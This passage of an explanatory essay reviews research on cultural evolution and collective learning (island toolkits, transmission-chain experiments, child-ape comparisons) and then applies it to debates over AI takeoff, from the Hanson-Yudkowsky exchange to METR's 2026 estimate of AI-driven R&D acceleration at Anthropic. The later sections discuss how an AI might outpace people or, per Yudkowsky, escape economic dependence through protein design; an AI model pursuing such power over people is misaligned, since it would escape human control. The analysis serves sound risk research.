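If the theory is right, larger populations should generally have more tools, or more complicated ones. Testing this on a continent is difficult because neighbouring groups learn from one another. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd therefore studied islands in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), comparing the fishing tools that ten Pacific societies had around the time of early European contact. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool averaging 3.2 parts each, while Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had 71 kinds averaging 6.6 parts.

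Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula but only five or six times as many kinds of tool, so the effect of population flattens as numbers grow, as a logarithm does. The relationship is also loose. The Trobriand Islands had about 8,000 people and 19 kinds of tool, while Yap had about 4,800 people and 43. The sample is only ten societies, and *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* argues that the Pacific data do not support Henrich's model at all.

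Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Kline and Boyd's study supported the prediction, as did one by Mark Collard and colleagues on 45 societies that farmed or herded. The other six did not, and four of those found that toolkits varied only with measures of environmental risk, such as how likely people were to go hungry if a hunt failed. Vaesen and colleagues added that larger societies have more specialists. A full-time blacksmith gets more practice than a farmer who occasionally makes a hoe, so a large society could have better tools even if its size did nothing to improve copying.

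Henrich and colleagues objected to the count, saying that three of the six negative studies used the same or very similar data and that another contained no test. Their main complaint was that the negative studies did not measure the model's N, which is the number of people who learn from one another and need not match the number in any one tribe. One data set treated nine Shoshone groups in the western United States as separate populations, although Shoshone groups intermarried and held rituals together. The population figures were also doubtful. For 14 of 15 Californian groups, they differed from those in another standard source, which gave one group 3,900 people instead of 360.

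The complaint is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a small group has a large toolkit, the theory's defenders can always say that the group must have been learning from its neighbours. Ruling that out would require measuring contact between groups separately, for example from traded materials, before looking at their tools. Until then, the best evidence comes from the small number of isolated islands.

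### Whom people copy

Vaesen and colleagues also reject the assumption that learners copy the best person. They cite studies in which people in small societies said they had learned mainly from their parents. In their simulations, population size was not linked to skill when learners copied either only their parents or whatever most people did.

Henrich and colleagues reply that people often learn from their parents first and from experts later. Aka hunter-gatherers in central Africa told researchers that their parents had taught them most of their skills. But according to the same study, boys also learned from great elephant hunters, and healers learned from well-known shamans. In another study in the region, people also said they had learned from their parents, yet their beliefs about forbidden foods did not match their parents'. People asked who taught them may name their first teacher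 and forget later ones. This reply seems convincing to me, since the model requires only that some learners seek out better teachers.

Adrian Bell's 2015 study of weavers in Tonga supplies some of the measurements the model lacks. Women there were learning a technique that had impressed Captain Cook's expedition but later died out. People were reconstructing it from a tattered museum piece. The women's skill levels followed a Gumbel distribution, as Henrich had assumed. Bell estimated α and β from these levels and found that losses were plausible if the teachers were not skilled enough.

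Researchers also disagree about what happens once skill starts to fall. Vaesen and colleagues imagine people whose daily catch with nets drops from 100 fish to 90 as they lose skill. These people need not switch to a simpler method, because they might keep using nets, practise more or trade for food. Henrich and colleagues answer that many tools do not get worse gradually. People who forget how to make a bowstring, for example, no longer have a working bow. Both descriptions fit some tools, so the same drop in population could ruin archery and barely affect fishing.

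### Groups in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can set the size of a group and control who sees what. *Bigger groups make better tools*, in Science News Explores, reports that Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had 366 male students play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Players saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, which earned more but was easier to get wrong. After each round they could see how well the others had done and choose whom to copy. Small groups were much more likely to lose the ability to make the net and fall back on the arrowhead, while large groups more often kept both tools and improved them.

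Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. This disagreement makes other experiments more important. In 2013 Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues gave each learner either one or five people to learn from. Over ten laboratory generations, learners with five teachers got better at using image-editing software, while those with one did not improve. When the first generation were trained knot-tiers, skill disappeared faster among learners with only one teacher. Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen had found no benefit from group size in 2010, which Henrich and colleagues attribute to the task being easy.

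These experiments make it likely that access to more people helps learners keep and improve a difficult skill. They provide less evidence about invention. In *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, Derex (2022) points out that most of them set a task with a fixed best answer. People folding paper aeroplanes, for example, are looking for the best shape that one sheet of paper can make, however many generations take part. Outside the laboratory, technology repeatedly overcomes such limits by using new physical effects. Early bicycles had pedals fixed to the front wheel, so makers built bigger front wheels to gain speed, until the machines became dangerously unstable. The chain drive then made a fast bicycle possible with wheels of ordinary size. Nobody knows whether doubling a population doubles the rate of such discoveries or barely changes it.

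Groups sometimes find better solutions when their members are less connected. Derex and Boyd (2016) had groups search for the best combination of ingredients for an imaginary medicine. In some groups everyone could see everyone else's results, while other groups of the same size were only partly connected. According to *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence*, the partly connected groups kept a wider range of solutions and were better at finding effective new combinations. In fully connected groups, players quickly copied whoever was ahead and stopped exploring alternatives that might have led to better combinations.

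Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, give the electric car as a historical parallel. Over a third of the cars made in the United States in 1900 were electric, but electric cars almost vanished after Ford introduced the Model T in 1908. Henrich and Muthukrishna think the country settled too early on an inferior technology. They may be right, but batteries were also poor at the time, and a less connected America might have dropped electric cars too. The experiment is better evidence, and it applies to any group of learners that can copy the current leader instantly, as AI agents that share files can.

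Derex's 2026 entry gives population size "a key role" in cumulative culture and does not list that role among the main controversies. Derex ran two of the experiments and co-wrote the reply to Vaesen, so the entry gives one side's view of the debate. A more cautious reading is that population size and connection affect how much a population knows in some conditions, and that researchers can't yet say how large the effect was for most of human history.

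### Luck, recombination and small improvements

Muthukrishna and Henrich used the term "collective brain" in 2016 for a population whose members learn from one another and so innovate together. They compare an inventor to a neuron, because an invention rarely requires a specific person, just as a thought does not require a specific neuron.

Luck is one way populations gain knowledge. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin after mould contaminated a dish of bacteria. The accident was useful because he already knew enough about bacteria to see that something was killing them. The more people have the relevant knowledge, the more likely one of them will notice the next such accident.

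New things also come from recombining old ones. Gutenberg's printing press combined movable metal type, oil-based ink and the kind of screw press used for wine. None of these would have reached him if he had lived in an isolated village.

The remaining source is small improvements, which can add up even when nobody fully understands why a technique works (the experiments on this are part of a separate dispute about individual reasoning). *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (2022) names three things that affect all these sources: how much people interact, how accurately they pass on what they know, and how varied their knowledge is. The paradox is that variety gives people more to combine but makes it harder for them to understand one another and work together.

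If ideas come mostly from what is already in circulation, several people should often reach the same one independently, as happened with calculus, the telephone and natural selection. Henrich and Muthukrishna also report a study by Winkler and colleagues of American patents from 1880 to 1940. Counties with more people produced more patents per person, and the effect was stronger where surnames, a rough measure of differences in background, were more varied. Inventive people may have moved to these counties, so Winkler and colleagues compared people with the same surname in different counties. They also used famines abroad and the routes of new railways to find places where immigrants had arrived for reasons unrelated to invention.

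Independent discovery is evidence that progress doesn't depend on any one genius, but it is weaker evidence that individual ability doesn't matter. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, but both were extraordinary mathematicians, and thousands of other people had access to the same books and didn't invent it.

### Intelligence as something people inherit

Henrich and Muthukrishna also argue that the collective brain makes its members individually more intelligent. A person who has learned inherited tools for thinking, such as counting systems and fractions, can solve problems that an equally gifted person without them cannot. Culture also affects what people accept as evidence, such as whether a dream counts. Even scores on intelligence tests depend partly on what a society teaches. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018, from studies with more than 600,000 participants,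 that each additional year of education raises IQ by roughly one to five points.

They treat institutions in the same way. Courts, parliaments and scientific journals have rules about who may speak, what counts as a good reason and how a group reaches a decision. People developed these rules over generations, often by keeping what seemed to work. With good rules, a group can make better decisions than its members would make alone. Bostrom treats peer review as a way to improve what individual brains started. Henrich and Muthukrishna would add that those brains could do science only because they had inherited numbers, writing and standards of evidence.

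Education cannot explain everything, though. Two people with the same schooling can still differ greatly in ability, and a chimpanzee raised in a human home does not learn fractions. Henrich and Muthukrishna accept that brains matter. They say the human lineage gained about 56 billion neurons over two million years, but argue that natural selection favoured the extra neurons because they helped people learn from others and pass knowledge on, rather than solve problems alone.

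## Culture or individual reasoning as the source of human success, from 2007

Both brains and culture clearly contributed to human success. People ten thousand years ago had brains about as large as ours, so bigger brains can't explain the power humans have gained since. But access to culture can't explain everything either, because chimpanzees raised in human homes don't develop human-level abilities. Researchers disagree about what first set humans apart from chimpanzees. Humans may reason better about how things work, they may learn better from one another, or the two abilities may have evolved together. The answer matters for step 2 of the risk argument, because writers support that step by comparing people with other apes.

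### Toddlers and apes

If humans differ from apes mainly in how they learn from others, small children should be ahead at social tasks before they are ahead at anything else. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children had been talking for about a year. All of them took the same 16 tests, some about objects and some about other individuals:

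| Tests | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tests | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tests | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution (social) | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using someone's cues to find a reward (social) | 84% | 63% | 65% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick (physical) | 23% | 74% | 38% |

In one copying task, an experimenter showed how to open a plastic tube with a treat inside. The toddlers followed the example, while the apes tried to bite or break the tube, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*. Copying accounts for about two thirds of the children's lead over chimpanzees on the social tests, although it made up only three of the 35 social trials. The lead would have been much smaller if copying had been given less weight.

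Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have special social skills. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of test. The children's better performance than the chimpanzees on three tasks about causes, such as locating a reward by the noise it made, fits this conclusion less well. They therefore allowed that the human advantage might lie in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions.

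The primatologist Frans de Waal objected in the Los Angeles Times that the children were tested by their own species and the apes were not. He said this might not matter in tasks about objects but could matter a great deal in tasks about the tester. Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated this objection and wrote that the tester's species made no clear difference in earlier studies of the same social tasks, and that the children were shyer than the apes.

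Shyness is only part of the problem with such comparisons. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) criticised them more broadly in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*. According to the University of Portsmouth's *Environment, more than evolution, might underlie human-ape differences in social cognition*, they argued that apes from institutions have had little practice with Western gestures such as pointing, which children from Western families see every day. Chimpanzees also copy other chimpanzees better than the 10% score suggests. In *Faithful replication of foraging techniques along cultural transmission chains*, Horner, Whiten and colleagues (2006) found that chimpanzees, like children, passed a way of getting food along a chain of individuals.

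The chimpanzees in the 2007 study were ten years old on average, so the equal scores on physical tests came from comparing toddlers with much older animals. *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber et al., 2014) compared children and apes of the same ages. At two, the children were ahead on social tasks but level with the apes on physical ones. By four, they were ahead on both, while the apes' physical skills had not improved. Two more years of conversation and teaching could explain the children's new lead on physical tasks, but so could a human ability to reason that matures after the age of two.

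### Improving a wheel without understanding it

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Robert Boyd and colleagues reported an experiment on whether people need to understand a device to improve it. They arranged French students in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. Every student after the first saw the previous student's last two settings and the resulting speeds. A wheel speeds up more easily when its weights are near the hub, and it starts better when its centre of mass is in the right place.

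The first students' final wheels averaged 124 metres an hour and the fifth students' averaged 146, close to the maximum of about 154. Each student then predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster, or answered that there was no difference. The first students got 4.6 right on average and the last got 4.5, compared with about 3.3 for guessing. So the students understood a little about the wheel, but the later ones built faster wheels without understanding more.

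In another 14 chains, students also passed on a written theory, but this did not make the wheels faster. Most theories covered only one of the two factors, or neither. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, probably because they stopped trying the wheels that would have taught them about the other.

Osiurak and Reynaud (2019), in *The elephant in the room*, reply that the experiment refutes only an "omniscient" kind of reasoning that nobody has. People reason about objects from beliefs that are often wrong or incomplete but can still suggest useful things to try. The students clearly had some such beliefs, since a chain had only 25 attempts to find good settings among 20,736 possibilities (12 positions on each of four spokes). The researcher Olivier Morin made a similar point in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology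 without Really Understanding It*: students avoided settings that would have made both acceleration and speed worse.

Osiurak and Reynaud think that reasoning about physical objects made cumulative culture possible, and that learning from others only speeds it up. They accept that no one is clever enough to work out everything needed to survive in a habitat, but argue that everyone is clever enough to learn each piece. In their experiments, chains of people built wire towers or paper aeroplanes. The best predictor of improvement was how well the learners reasoned about objects, whether they watched the previous builder or only talked to them. This is good evidence that reasoning helps people learn from others, but weaker evidence about which ability came first, since every participant already had both.

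A third version of the wheel experiment casts doubt on the test of understanding. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 90 people in Gothenburg. Scores on the ten pairs were again unrelated to wheel speed, but people with faster wheels wrote better theories, and the theories improved over the first four generations. Högberg and colleagues argue that the original test was flawed because participants had practised building wheels but then had to compare pictures of them. The criticism is fair, but each person had read the previous person's theory, so good theories may have been passed down the chain alongside fast wheels without making the wheels faster.

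### What bow makers know

Students who spend half an hour with an unfamiliar wheel are a poor substitute for people who depend on a tool for food, so Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood studied the Hadza of northern Tanzania. Over 95% of Hadza men own a bow, and boys start making their own at about three. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) reports that Harris and Wood asked 64 skilled bow makers how various changes to a bow would affect the arrow's speed or the noise, including whether the arrow would fly faster if the string sat further from the bow.

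The bow makers understood only some of these effects, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom. Older men knew no more about causes than younger ones, and no group of experts stood out. Harris concluded that people can make and pass on a complex tool with partial understanding, but he did not think this ruled out a role for reasoning. Boyd also co-wrote the wheel study, so the two results don't come from independent groups.

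These men had inherited a bow that already worked. Whoever improved it in the past may have understood more than they do, or may have been lucky. Understanding is also more useful when circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives the example of someone who can no longer get the usual materials. A person who knows why a technique works can look for a substitute, while one who has only memorised the steps may not know which are safe to change. Humans have spread into almost every habitat on land, so they must have faced this problem many times.

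### The cognitive niche

The main rival to Henrich's account, which the psychologist Steven Pinker presents in *The cognitive niche* (2010), gives a central place to humans' spread into new habitats. Pinker argues that humans specialise in reasoning about causes. Plants and animals need many generations to evolve new defences such as poisons, shells and speed, but people can work out a trap or a way to remove a poison within a lifetime.

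In Pinker's account, intelligence evolved together with cooperation and language, so he does not credit human success to lone geniuses. Someone who explains how to build a trap still knows how to build it, so people lose little by sharing knowledge and can gain by trading it. He and Henrich therefore agree that people depend on what others tell them. They disagree about how much human success depends on people understanding the techniques they use. If Pinker is right, capable people should often be able to solve the problems of a new place on their own. The deaths of Burke and Wills in Australia count against this, though the two men had only weeks to solve theirs. The wheel and the bows count against any version of his account in which people must fully understand a technique before they can improve it or pass it on.

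### Ways of thinking that people learn

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argued in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that people learn some of their ways of thinking from others, as well as what to think. She compares these ways of thinking to reading. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for humans to have evolved a special ability to read. Yet learning to read changes the brain, and practised readers can't help reading a word they see. Heyes thinks children learn to imitate and to understand other minds in much the same way. In her view, genes contribute less specific advantages, such as a friendlier temperament, more attention to faces and voices, and more powerful general learning and memory.

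If she is right, Herrmann's toddlers did well on social tests partly because adults had been teaching them social skills for two and a half years. Some evidence from Nicaragua supports her account of how people come to understand other minds. Deaf people there created a new sign language in the 1970s and 1980s, and its first users had few signs for thinking and knowing. As adults they were worse than younger signers at predicting what someone with a false belief would do, and they improved after they learned more of those signs. This suggests language helps people reason about beliefs, but it doesn't show that the whole ability is learned.

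Other researchers think that natural selection improved social learning and individual reasoning together. Someone who learns well from others gains more from a good memory, because they have more worth remembering. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* by comparing Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. Both groups lived in similar zoo conditions, and the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. The result fits the theory, but two species can differ for many reasons besides their social lives.

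Competition is another possible cause. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* describes two processes that could have reinforced themselves while human brains roughly tripled in size. In one, shared knowledge favoured better learners, who added to that knowledge. In the other, people needed to outwit rivals who were also becoming cleverer. Both may have operated at once, and we can't tell from skulls alone how much each contributed.

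### What other animals can copy

Many researchers used to think that only humans could learn from others a skill they could not have invented alone. Two studies from 2024 challenge this. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a box that released peanuts if an animal fetched a wooden ball, held a drawer open, put the ball in and closed the drawer. None managed it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned the skill within two months.

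Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a box in which they had to push a blue tab aside before they could push a red one and reach sugar solution. Untrained bees failed even when their colony had the box for 24 days. The researchers trained some bees by temporarily rewarding the first step. Fifteen other bees then spent time with a trained one, and five of them learned both steps without ever getting a reward for the first.

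A bumblebee's brain has about a million neurons, so this kind of learning does not require a large brain. *The origins of human cumulative culture* adds that other species have most of the abilities, including teaching, that were once thought to explain human culture. But in both 2024 studies humans designed the technique and taught it to the first animals, and neither study showed the animals improving it over generations. Later that year, Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman proposed that human culture is special because it is open-ended, meaning that people keep finding new things to build on, while animal traditions soon stop developing.

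### Comparing AI with people and chimpanzees

Pinker's account supports step 2 most directly. People overcame other species by inventing faster than those species could evolve, and an AI that invented much faster than people might have a similar advantage over people. The comparison is imperfect because people, unlike a species of fish, can notice a plan and respond within days.

Henrich attributes most of the gap between people and chimpanzees to the fact that people accumulate knowledge and chimpanzees hardly do. People and AI systems both start with a vast stock of human knowledge, so better reasoning alone should give an AI less of an advantage over people than people have over chimpanzees. The advantage could still be large if copies of an AI shared what they learned, as Ngo expects, and so accumulated knowledge faster than people do.

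Heyes's view removes one reason to think machines will stay limited. If people learn some of their most important thinking skills from others, a machine may be able to learn them too, without a copy of the human brain.

All of these accounts leave open that small differences between minds could be harmful. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* suggests that a mind much like a chimpanzee's would need only small changes in social tolerance, self-control, working memory and attention to rely more on learning from others. An even simpler possible explanation for this reliance is slow physical development. Human babies can't explore on their own as young chimpanzees do, so they spend their first year watching their caregivers. Kliesch proposed this explanation, and Moore (2025) calls it elegant in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*.

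In Henrich's 2004 model, a modest improvement in copying can decide whether knowledge grows at all. With β at 1, a population of 400 slowly loses a skill when α is 7 but steadily improves it when α is 6. Someone can therefore believe that culture made humans powerful and still fear an AI that is only slightly better than people in some crucial respect. Paul Christiano also considers this possibility when he discusses the chimpanzee comparison. But chimpanzees and humans are on opposite sides of a threshold that people and AI systems may both have passed already, and nobody knows whether there is another one above it. The human change also took a very long time to have its full effect, since people anatomically much like us lived for nearly 300,000 years before anyone farmed.

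## Disputes over whether AI could improve itself rapidly, from 2008

If a new kind of mind needs thousands of years to turn its abilities into power, as humans did, everyone else has time to respond. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how much time AI would leave for a response in a long series of blog posts. MIRI published the posts in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself extremely quickly.

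Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. They disagreed about whether a single AI could go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful suddenly and without warning. Hanson put the chance below 1% and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10%.

### One project against the whole economy

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that finds a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and continues until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better tools, including tools for building tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But these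 inventions never made the team radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and a few years later it lost most of its funding and broke up.

Hanson doubted that a few more key ideas would have saved Engelbart. Most tools, he wrote, also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He had applied similar reasoning to AI in *Two draft papers*, an earlier message to a mailing list. A person can share ideas inside her own head far more easily than with anyone else, yet most innovation comes from ideas that people share, because one person innovates so slowly compared with the whole economy. An AI only modestly better at sharing knowledge internally would therefore remain one contributor among many, and it would need an enormous advantage to pull ahead alone.

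Yudkowsky thought AI could improve rapidly because of recursion, the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability. A computer mouse makes an engineer slightly faster, but she designs the next tool with the same brain. An AI that redesigned its own program would start the next redesign with a better one. He thought the whole process might take as little as a week, but said his argument would still hold if it took two years.

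The dispute depended largely on how easily other people could copy each improvement. Hanson noted that the first living things left no trace of any rivals, whereas farming and industry spread wealth and power more evenly, mainly because information had begun to leak more easily. Yudkowsky replied that AIs could not easily trade what they knew. If two AIs with different designs each learn to recognise an apple, their internal concepts are in effect written in different languages. Hanson answered that visionaries often build incompatible systems, but commercial developers try much harder to share standards. He also thought a machine would have to inherit large parts of what humans already knew, and called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right architecture.

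Language models fit neither forecast well. Developers feed raw text into a fairly general architecture, which Hanson thought would fail. But the text is the human inheritance he said a machine would need, and models have needed vastly more of it than Yudkowsky expected of a well-designed mind. As Yudkowsky predicted, one company's model can't simply absorb another's parameters, but it can learn from text the other model writes. Ideas also spread when researchers change jobs and read one another's papers. Yudkowsky later used leaks of this kind to explain why the leading country doesn't pull ever further ahead as its knowledge grows. By the same reasoning, an AI company that wants to pull ahead has to stop the leaks.

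### The case that civilisation does the improving

In his 2017 essay, François Chollet rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion more completely than Hanson had. The no-free-lunch argument was only part of his case. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's summary that most human intelligence lies in civilisation and that the environment, not the brain, is the present bottleneck. Chollet compared making only the brain more powerful to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which doesn't increase output if the rest of the line stays the same. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing, little knowledge to draw on and few hard problems to practise on.

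Chollet applied this to AI design. He argued that no person could build a superhuman AI alone, but that billions of people, with their books, computers and mathematics, might eventually do it together. He concluded that the resulting AI, like any one of its makers, could contribute to the next AI but could not produce it by itself.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang reached a similar conclusion in *The New Yorker* in 2021. According to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang was arguing against the idea that programs could design better versions of themselves without end. Chiang accepted that recursive self-improvement happens, but in civilisation as a whole, not in individuals. In *Until Its Time Comes*, de Vries agrees with this point but thinks another of Chiang's assumptions undermines his essay.

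Decimal notation illustrates what Chiang had in mind. It makes arithmetic easier for everybody who learns it, and some of those people go on to invent further mathematics, but it doesn't give anyone a better brain. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish "intelligence", an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology. Human techne has grown enormously while human intelligence has changed little, which is good evidence that techne can grow without better brains. It is much weaker evidence about what better brains would add, because brains have not improved quickly at any point in history.

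### Yudkowsky's objections

Chollet described believers in an intelligence explosion as equating intelligence with the ability of individual agents. In the reply MIRI published, Yudkowsky said the word "individual" added nothing to the argument, because from outside it matters little whether a system consists of one agent or a hundred, as long as it pursues goals coherently. He is right about the danger, since a hundred cooperating AIs could do as much harm as one, but he assumes coherence, which human groups often lack. Yudkowsky himself cited the chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who were coordinating online. He attributed their loss to the slowness of human speech and expected computers to combine their efforts better. The game is weak evidence that one mind can do without a collective, because Kasparov had studied openings and strategies developed by generations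 of other players.

Chollet also argued that if brains were what mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems thought unsolvable and take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that all human brains have nearly the same design. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the complete set much. Complicated abilities therefore tend to be universal or absent, he argued, and even Einstein had no major mental mechanism that other people lacked. The limits of exceptional humans therefore don't show the limits of AI, just as the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket didn't show that humans couldn't reach the Moon.

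So the modest power of human geniuses does not set a limit for machines. But Yudkowsky's own comparison is also open to dispute. He attributes the gap between people and chimpanzees to differences in their brains. If Henrich is right, much of that gap comes from differences in accumulated culture.

Yudkowsky's most striking example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind announced in 2017. Unlike the earlier AlphaGo, which first studied records of human games, it started with only the rules. It played millions of games against itself and after three days was far better than any human, although people had studied Go for many centuries. Even a very talented person who had to work out Go strategy alone could not have beaten a professional. Yudkowsky saw no strong reason why a later system could not overtake human knowledge of science or reasoning in a similar way, arguing that human civilisation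 had also taught itself.

The example refutes any general claim that one system can't overtake knowledge a culture has accumulated. It is less informative about science, because a computer can play a complete game of Go in moments and determine the winner with certainty. No program can simulate a drug's effects on the human body that reliably, so a system learning about drugs has to wait for experiments. AI research lies in between, because a computer can run the experiments but the large ones are slow and expensive.

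Chollet also argued that many systems help to improve themselves without improving explosively. Better robots make better robots, and an empire can use its army to conquer the means to raise a bigger one, but other parts of the system become bottlenecks. For example, if a researcher spends half her day coding and half waiting for results, instant coding can at most double her output. Chollet thought science showed the same pattern, judging that physics had advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, although far more people worked on it in the later period.

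Yudkowsky agreed that recent science had progressed steadily, but he blamed bureaucracy and the need to teach every new person from scratch, which software could avoid by being copied. He said that the growth of world output refuted the claim that such systems grow only linearly, and that people had found ways round one bottleneck after another. He guessed that making AI researchers think 1,000 times faster might speed up their progress only 50-fold, which would still be a very large change.

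The growth of world output is good evidence against Chollet's claim about linear growth, but it supports his view of who does the improving, since no single person or company produced it. Vinding argues that asking whether intelligence can explode is basically asking whether the economy can. He accepts that economic growth has sped up sharply before, but thinks recent trends give some reason to doubt that it will again.

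Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might escape this dependence if it could design proteins that fold into any chosen shape. It might then build its own biological machinery and stop needing most of what the economy produces. AI systems can now design many useful proteins, but they still need laboratories to make and test them. Designing a protein is also much easier than designing machinery that maintains and copies itself, so this progress is only a partial test of his suggestion.

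### What evolution was selecting for

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano criticised the chimpanzee comparison on different grounds in a 2018 essay on how quickly AI might take off. He accepted that humans became vastly more powerful than chimpanzees within a short stretch of evolutionary time. But he argued that for most of our ancestors' history, natural selection had not favoured being good at science, technology or passing on culture, because these abilities brought little advantage. Fairly simple changes that would have greatly improved them could therefore go unused for millions of years. Once the abilities became useful, natural selection could improve them quickly.

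AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system useful. If a simple change would make a model much better at programming, they have a strong reason to look for it now. Christiano therefore expected somebody to build a moderately powerful AI before anybody built an overwhelmingly powerful one. He still expected rapid change. In his "slow" takeoff, world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year, and even that would be far faster than any growth on record.

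His argument is persuasive for abilities that developers can measure and reward, but weaker for abilities they can't yet train directly. Those could remain poor for years and then improve suddenly when someone finds a way to train them, much as human culture did.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

All these predictions came before AI systems did much AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published the most direct evidence so far in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

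The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these figures:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
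| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The lower figure for all developers might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. METR also considered whether Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

The cause is harder to establish. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the change.

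Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more of it. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under this formula, doubling labour alone raises progress by 46%, and doubling research compute as well raises it by 100%. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below half once the extra compute is counted separately. This division is partly an accounting choice, because the company might not have found the extra computers worth buying without the AI's help. But it matters for the collective argument, because an AI that supplies unlimited labour still has to wait for computers that other companies build and power.

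Figures on programming also show friction. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers accomplished, assuming the new code was as good as the old and no wordier. Some of his colleagues disagree. Even on his estimate, research output grew less than code output. Both Chollet and Yudkowsky expected some loss of this kind, but Chollet thought it would cancel the acceleration, which hasn't happened so far.

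Many close observers had expected less. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR's team had not foreseen substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the finding that bears most directly on Chollet's argument.

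### Tasks with clear answers and tasks without

Later that month METR published new estimates of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart had shown time horizons doubling every four months. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

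Models did worse where success depended on judgement. Newsroom America describes a test in which the models had to design new ways of evaluating AI. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

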